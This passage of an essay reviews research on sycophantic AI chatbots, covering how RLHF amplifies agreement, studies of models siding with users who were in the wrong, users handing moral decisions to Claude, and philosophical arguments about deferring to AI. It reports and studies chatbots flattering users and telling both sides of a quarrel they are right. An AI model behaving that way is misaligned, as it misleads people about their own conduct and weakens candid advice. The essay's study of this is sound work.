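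Training can also turn a slight preference into a strong habit, a process that *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines. Suppose two replies are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and raters pick that one 55% of the time. In the usual model of such choices, the gap between the two scores is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training then changes the odds of the agreeing reply as follows:

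new odds = old odds × e^(score gap / β)

The number β sets how heavily the company penalises departures from the original model. If β is 0.1 and the chatbot agreed half the time before training, it will agree 88% of the time afterwards. The raters favoured agreement by only 55–45, but training pushes the chatbot towards whichever reply scores higher.

### When the algorithm is the mirror

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 language models approved of what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models approved 49% more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose 2,000 posts where the community had voted that the poster was in the wrong, and the models took the poster's side in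 51% of them.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* describes other research which found that models may endorse either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose account they receive. If two sisters have fallen out over their mother's house and each gives the same chatbot her own account, it could tell both of them that they are right.

A sister who defers to a chatbot that follows her account is deferring to her own preconceptions, although the mirror argument for deference is that it helps people get around theirs. She may also hold them more firmly, because they now seem to come from somebody else.

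A sycophantic chatbot's criticism is better evidence than its approval. Suppose it sides with 90% of users who are in the right and 51% of those who are in the wrong. Someone who thought the chance of being right was 50% should raise it only to 64% if the chatbot agrees, but should lower it to 17% if it disagrees. (The 51% treats the votes of Reddit users as the truth about who was wrong, and they may have prejudices in common.)

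### Effects on certainty and conduct

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Some talked to a chatbot about as sycophantic as leading commercial systems, and the rest to one that was not sycophantic. On a seven-point scale, the first group rated themselves about one point more "in the right" and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint reports that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view, which may be one reason for the difference.

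The experiment measured willingness to apologise but did not check whether people later apologised. It also did not establish who was at fault in the quarrels, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the results cannot show whether the sycophantic one was worse than no advice.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include a group without advice. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money or how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before making their final choice, they talked for a few minutes to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning, or talked to neither.

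Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions made final choices about one standard deviation apart. The researchers tested whether the chatbots widened that gap.

| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its arguments that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in the gap between opposite leanings | 21% smaller | 3% smaller, which could be chance |

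The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, yet it moved people away from their first leaning. 82% of the 249 researchers who forecast the outcome had expected the opposite. The shift probably happened because people have already thought of most of the reasons on their own side. Suppose a chatbot gives five arguments for a user's leaning and three against. If the user already knew four of the five but only one of the three, they learn one new reason for it and two against.

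The two studies are compatible, because an ordinary chatbot could be better than no advice and worse than a candid adviser. The situations also differed, since Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot received a neutral description of each decision, while a chatbot asked about a quarrel gets only one side's account. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm when someone's identity or pride is involved.

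Conlon and Schwardmann's evidence on subjective decisions is weaker. People became more confident in those decisions after talking to the ordinary chatbot, and the researchers take this as a sign that the decisions improved. But the more sycophantic chatbot raised confidence more, even though it seemed to reduce errors less on tasks with correct answers.

### How often people hand over the decision

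In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs that users were handing over their judgement. They distinguished three risks: a person may come to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement, or hand over a decision or action that depends on personal values. A moderate case of handing over moral judgement would be a user who regularly asks the chatbot who is right and who is wrong. In a severe case, the user might trust no other source of moral guidance.

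Severe cases of each kind turned up in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. With moderate cases included and all three risks counted together, the rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% for health, and under 1% for software. People usually asked for these verdicts, with questions such as "am I wrong", and seldom argued with the answers. Some had the chatbot write every message to a partner and sent the text unchanged.

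Another Claude model did the classifying. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of human ratings, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The figures are therefore a better guide to where people hand over judgement than to exactly how often they do.

Sharma and colleagues stress that handing over a decision isn't necessarily harmful. It does harm if the person ends up acting against their own values, and about one conversation in 5,500 showed signs of this. Several people sent messages the chatbot had drafted, then regretted it because the messages didn't sound like them.

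The researchers found no case of someone clearly adopting a moral judgement at odds with their own values. But they could have detected one only if the person had said so in the same conversation. Someone who has gradually taken on a chatbot's view of their marriage may not notice that it differs from what they used to think.

Anthropic found less sycophancy in its own data than the Reddit results might suggest. A classifier found it in 9% of conversations where people asked for personal guidance, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These figures don't conflict with the Reddit figure of 51%, which came from older models and only from cases where a crowd thought the user was wrong. Sycophancy was about twice as common when the user had pushed back against what Claude said.

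### Does competition reward candour or flattery?

Companies that sell chatbots compete for users, so it matters what users like. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A company that trained on such ratings, or tried to keep its users, would have reason to flatter them.

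Yet Conlon and Schwardmann found no demand for extra flattery. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again. The researchers also tested 54 other models from eight companies. All were sycophantic, but sycophancy showed no clear upward trend after 2024.

These results are consistent if users like roughly the amount of flattery they already get. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred that amount to less, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that people preferred it to more. Competition would then discourage companies from making chatbots much more or less flattering. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an unusually flattering update to GPT-4o. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed the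 flattery and now use chatbots only for practical tasks.

Users may like more flattery than is good for them. Ratings can correct a chatbot only when users recognise the harm. In Sharma and colleagues' data, conversations in which people had acted against their values, and often said they regretted it, received fewer thumbs-up ratings than average, while those in which people had come to believe something false received more.

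A company can also choose to flatter users less than they seem to want. Anthropic trained newer models on invented relationship problems in which the user pushes back, and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor in conversations about relationships. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people's preference for a newer model over an older one was more than twice as strong as their preference about flattery, so a company with a better model can probably flatter less without losing many users. The research organisation Forethought adds that the way early AI systems behave will shape what users expect, and so what they later want to buy.

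### Why people follow some algorithms and abandon others

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Yet lay people may prefer advice they think comes from an algorithm. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found this preference even for a forecast of romantic attraction. It was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among experienced forecasters.

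The findings may differ because Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had watched the algorithm make mistakes, while those in the other study generally had not. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband will hardly ever see it proved wrong. Even if the advice is bad, she usually won't have the experience that puts people off algorithms elsewhere.

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019) that people trusted algorithms less with tasks they considered subjective, such as giving dating advice. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were also less eager to discuss a decision with a chatbot if it was a moral one, and more eager if it had a correct answer.

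But people who are reluctant to ask may still be influenced once they have an answer. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 801 people read replies about a quarrel and were told that either a person or an AI had written them. The label did not detectably change how much the replies swayed them. Anthropic cites a study by the UK's AI Security Institute in which people were very likely to adopt AI guidance, even when the stakes were high.

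People also accept an algorithm more readily if they can adjust its answer. Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule* describes an experiment in which Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to predict how students would rank in their class. Those who could move the algorithm's prediction by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentage points were more willing to use it. Their adjustments made the predictions less accurate, but they still did better than people who relied on their own judgement. Chatbot users have no such limit, so the woman with the post abroad can keep arguing until the reply suits her, and may still feel that she has taken advice.

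### Is it wrong to defer about right and wrong?

Some philosophers think that deferring to a chatbot's moral advice would be a defect even if the advice were reliable. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2014), Robert Howell imagines an app that answers moral questions as a map app gives directions. Few people mind depending on the map, but many feel uneasy about depending on the moral app. Howell traces the unease to character. A good person does the right thing, sees why it is right, and has feelings to match. For example, a father might well care whether his daughter came home because she loved him or because an app told her to.

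Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), puts more weight on understanding why something is wrong than on knowing that it is. If a trustworthy friend tells you that eating meat is wrong, you may come to know this without understanding why. You would then struggle to explain your view or to work out what it implies about leather shoes.

David Enoch replies in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that refusing to defer can put other people at risk. A man might tend to support his country's wars at first and later decide that they were unjust, while a friend usually judges them correctly from the start. When the next war approaches, the man is less likely to support an injustice if he defers to his friend. If he relies on his own judgement to exercise his moral understanding, he adds to the risk faced by the people who could die in the war.

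Enoch's argument is persuasive when someone has good evidence that the adviser is more reliable than they are. The man in the example has a sort of track record to go on, because he can compare his friend's judgements with the ones he reached himself after more thought. A person could keep a similar record for a chatbot by writing down its advice and checking a year later whether they had come to agree with it. The test would be fair only if the chatbot had not persuaded them in the meantime.

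We usually have no record of how good a sister's or a priest's past moral advice was either, yet few people think it improper to ask them. But a sister has known us for years and may have to live with the consequences of what she says. Human advisers also differ from one another, so if one priest gives bad advice about marriage, people in the next parish may hear something better. A moral error in a popular chatbot, however, could reach a large share of its users, and ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users by February 2026. Their friends might be of little help if they had consulted the same chatbot.

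Ferreira's *Inscrutable processes* offers a more general defence of following guidance one doesn't understand. Ferreira calls doing as one is told "mere conformity" when one doesn't know what justifies the instruction, and "knowing conformity" when one does. A child who stays away from a hot stove only because a parent said so is merely conforming, but still avoids the burn. A bank manager who follows an algorithm's rating of a loan is in a similar position. Ferreira sees both as a division of deliberative labour, in which one part of a system reasons and others act on the result. People can achieve more this way than if each had to understand everything, just as patients benefit from medicine they could not have worked out themselves.

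Ferreira accepts that mere conformity has drawbacks. Someone who doesn't know the reasons for a piece of guidance will struggle to extend it to a new case, much as Hills says of moral testimony. Conformity also fails where the aim is for people to understand, as in education. Still, it can be a step towards understanding, since children follow moral rules before they can explain them.

The defence assumes that the process reaches a worthwhile end, and Ferreira thinks an inscrutable process can be judged only by its outcomes. Anyone can recognise outcomes such as a burn or an unpaid loan. In the case of the woman and her father, people would first have to agree on what counts as a good outcome, which is part of what she is asking. Ferreira's argument therefore supports deferring to a chatbot about the means to an end she has already chosen, but gives her little reason to let it choose the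 end.

Sharma and colleagues go further and hold that people must discover their values for themselves. On this view, a chatbot that replaces the user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering the user, even if its advice is well meant. This seems too strong as a general rule, because a man who asks whether he was cruel to his son may need somebody to tell him that he was.

### Forecasts in place of verdicts

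On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests a compromise for voters in which the AI forecasts and the person decides, and he extends it to personal questions. If a user asked whether to marry someone, the AI would read whatever messages the user chose to share and might estimate an 85% chance of divorce within five years.

Including a forecast in the advice has the great advantage that somebody can score that part, which isn't possible for "you should marry him". If 1,000 couples marry after being told they have an 85% chance of divorcing within five years, about 850 of them should divorce in that time. A company could also test whether its AI was flattering people. For example, it might find that couples who seemed eager to marry received an average forecast of 30%, but 45% of them divorced.

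The feedback would still be selective, because no one could ever tell whether the forecast was right for couples who split up after reading it. The forecast might also help cause the divorce. A wife who has read that her chance of divorce is 85% may take the first bad argument as a sign that the marriage is ending, when she would otherwise have soon forgotten it.

An adviser that gives no verdict can also steer people by choosing which consequences to forecast. A chatbot could give the woman accurate figures for her future salary, her chances of promotion and the cost of a carer, and leave out how lonely her father would be. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the balance of a chatbot's arguments predicted its effect on decisions better than its flattery did. She would be safer if she listed what mattered to her before seeing any numbers, as the policymakers in Denver did before the experts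 rated the bullets. She could then ask the chatbot what she had left out.

Some choices also change the person who makes them, as the philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Suppose the chatbot correctly forecasts a 90% chance that the woman will be glad of her choice, whether she goes abroad or stays home. After ten years abroad she may care more about her work, and after ten years at home she may care more about her family. She can't tell from the forecasts which of those people to become, even though both forecasts are accurate.

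Other questions need more than a forecast. In one statement that Cheng and colleagues gave to the models, someone was considering pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work and submitting it. An AI that only forecast consequences might estimate the chance of getting caught, but it would be better to say that this is forgery and that the person shouldn't do it.

Alexander's compromise therefore works better for questions on which thoughtful people disagree than for those on which they agree. The company that trains a commercial chatbot mostly decides which questions belong in each group. If the chatbot gives a user only forecasts about her father, but a plain "no" about a forged signature, she is still relying on the company's judgement about which moral questions are open.
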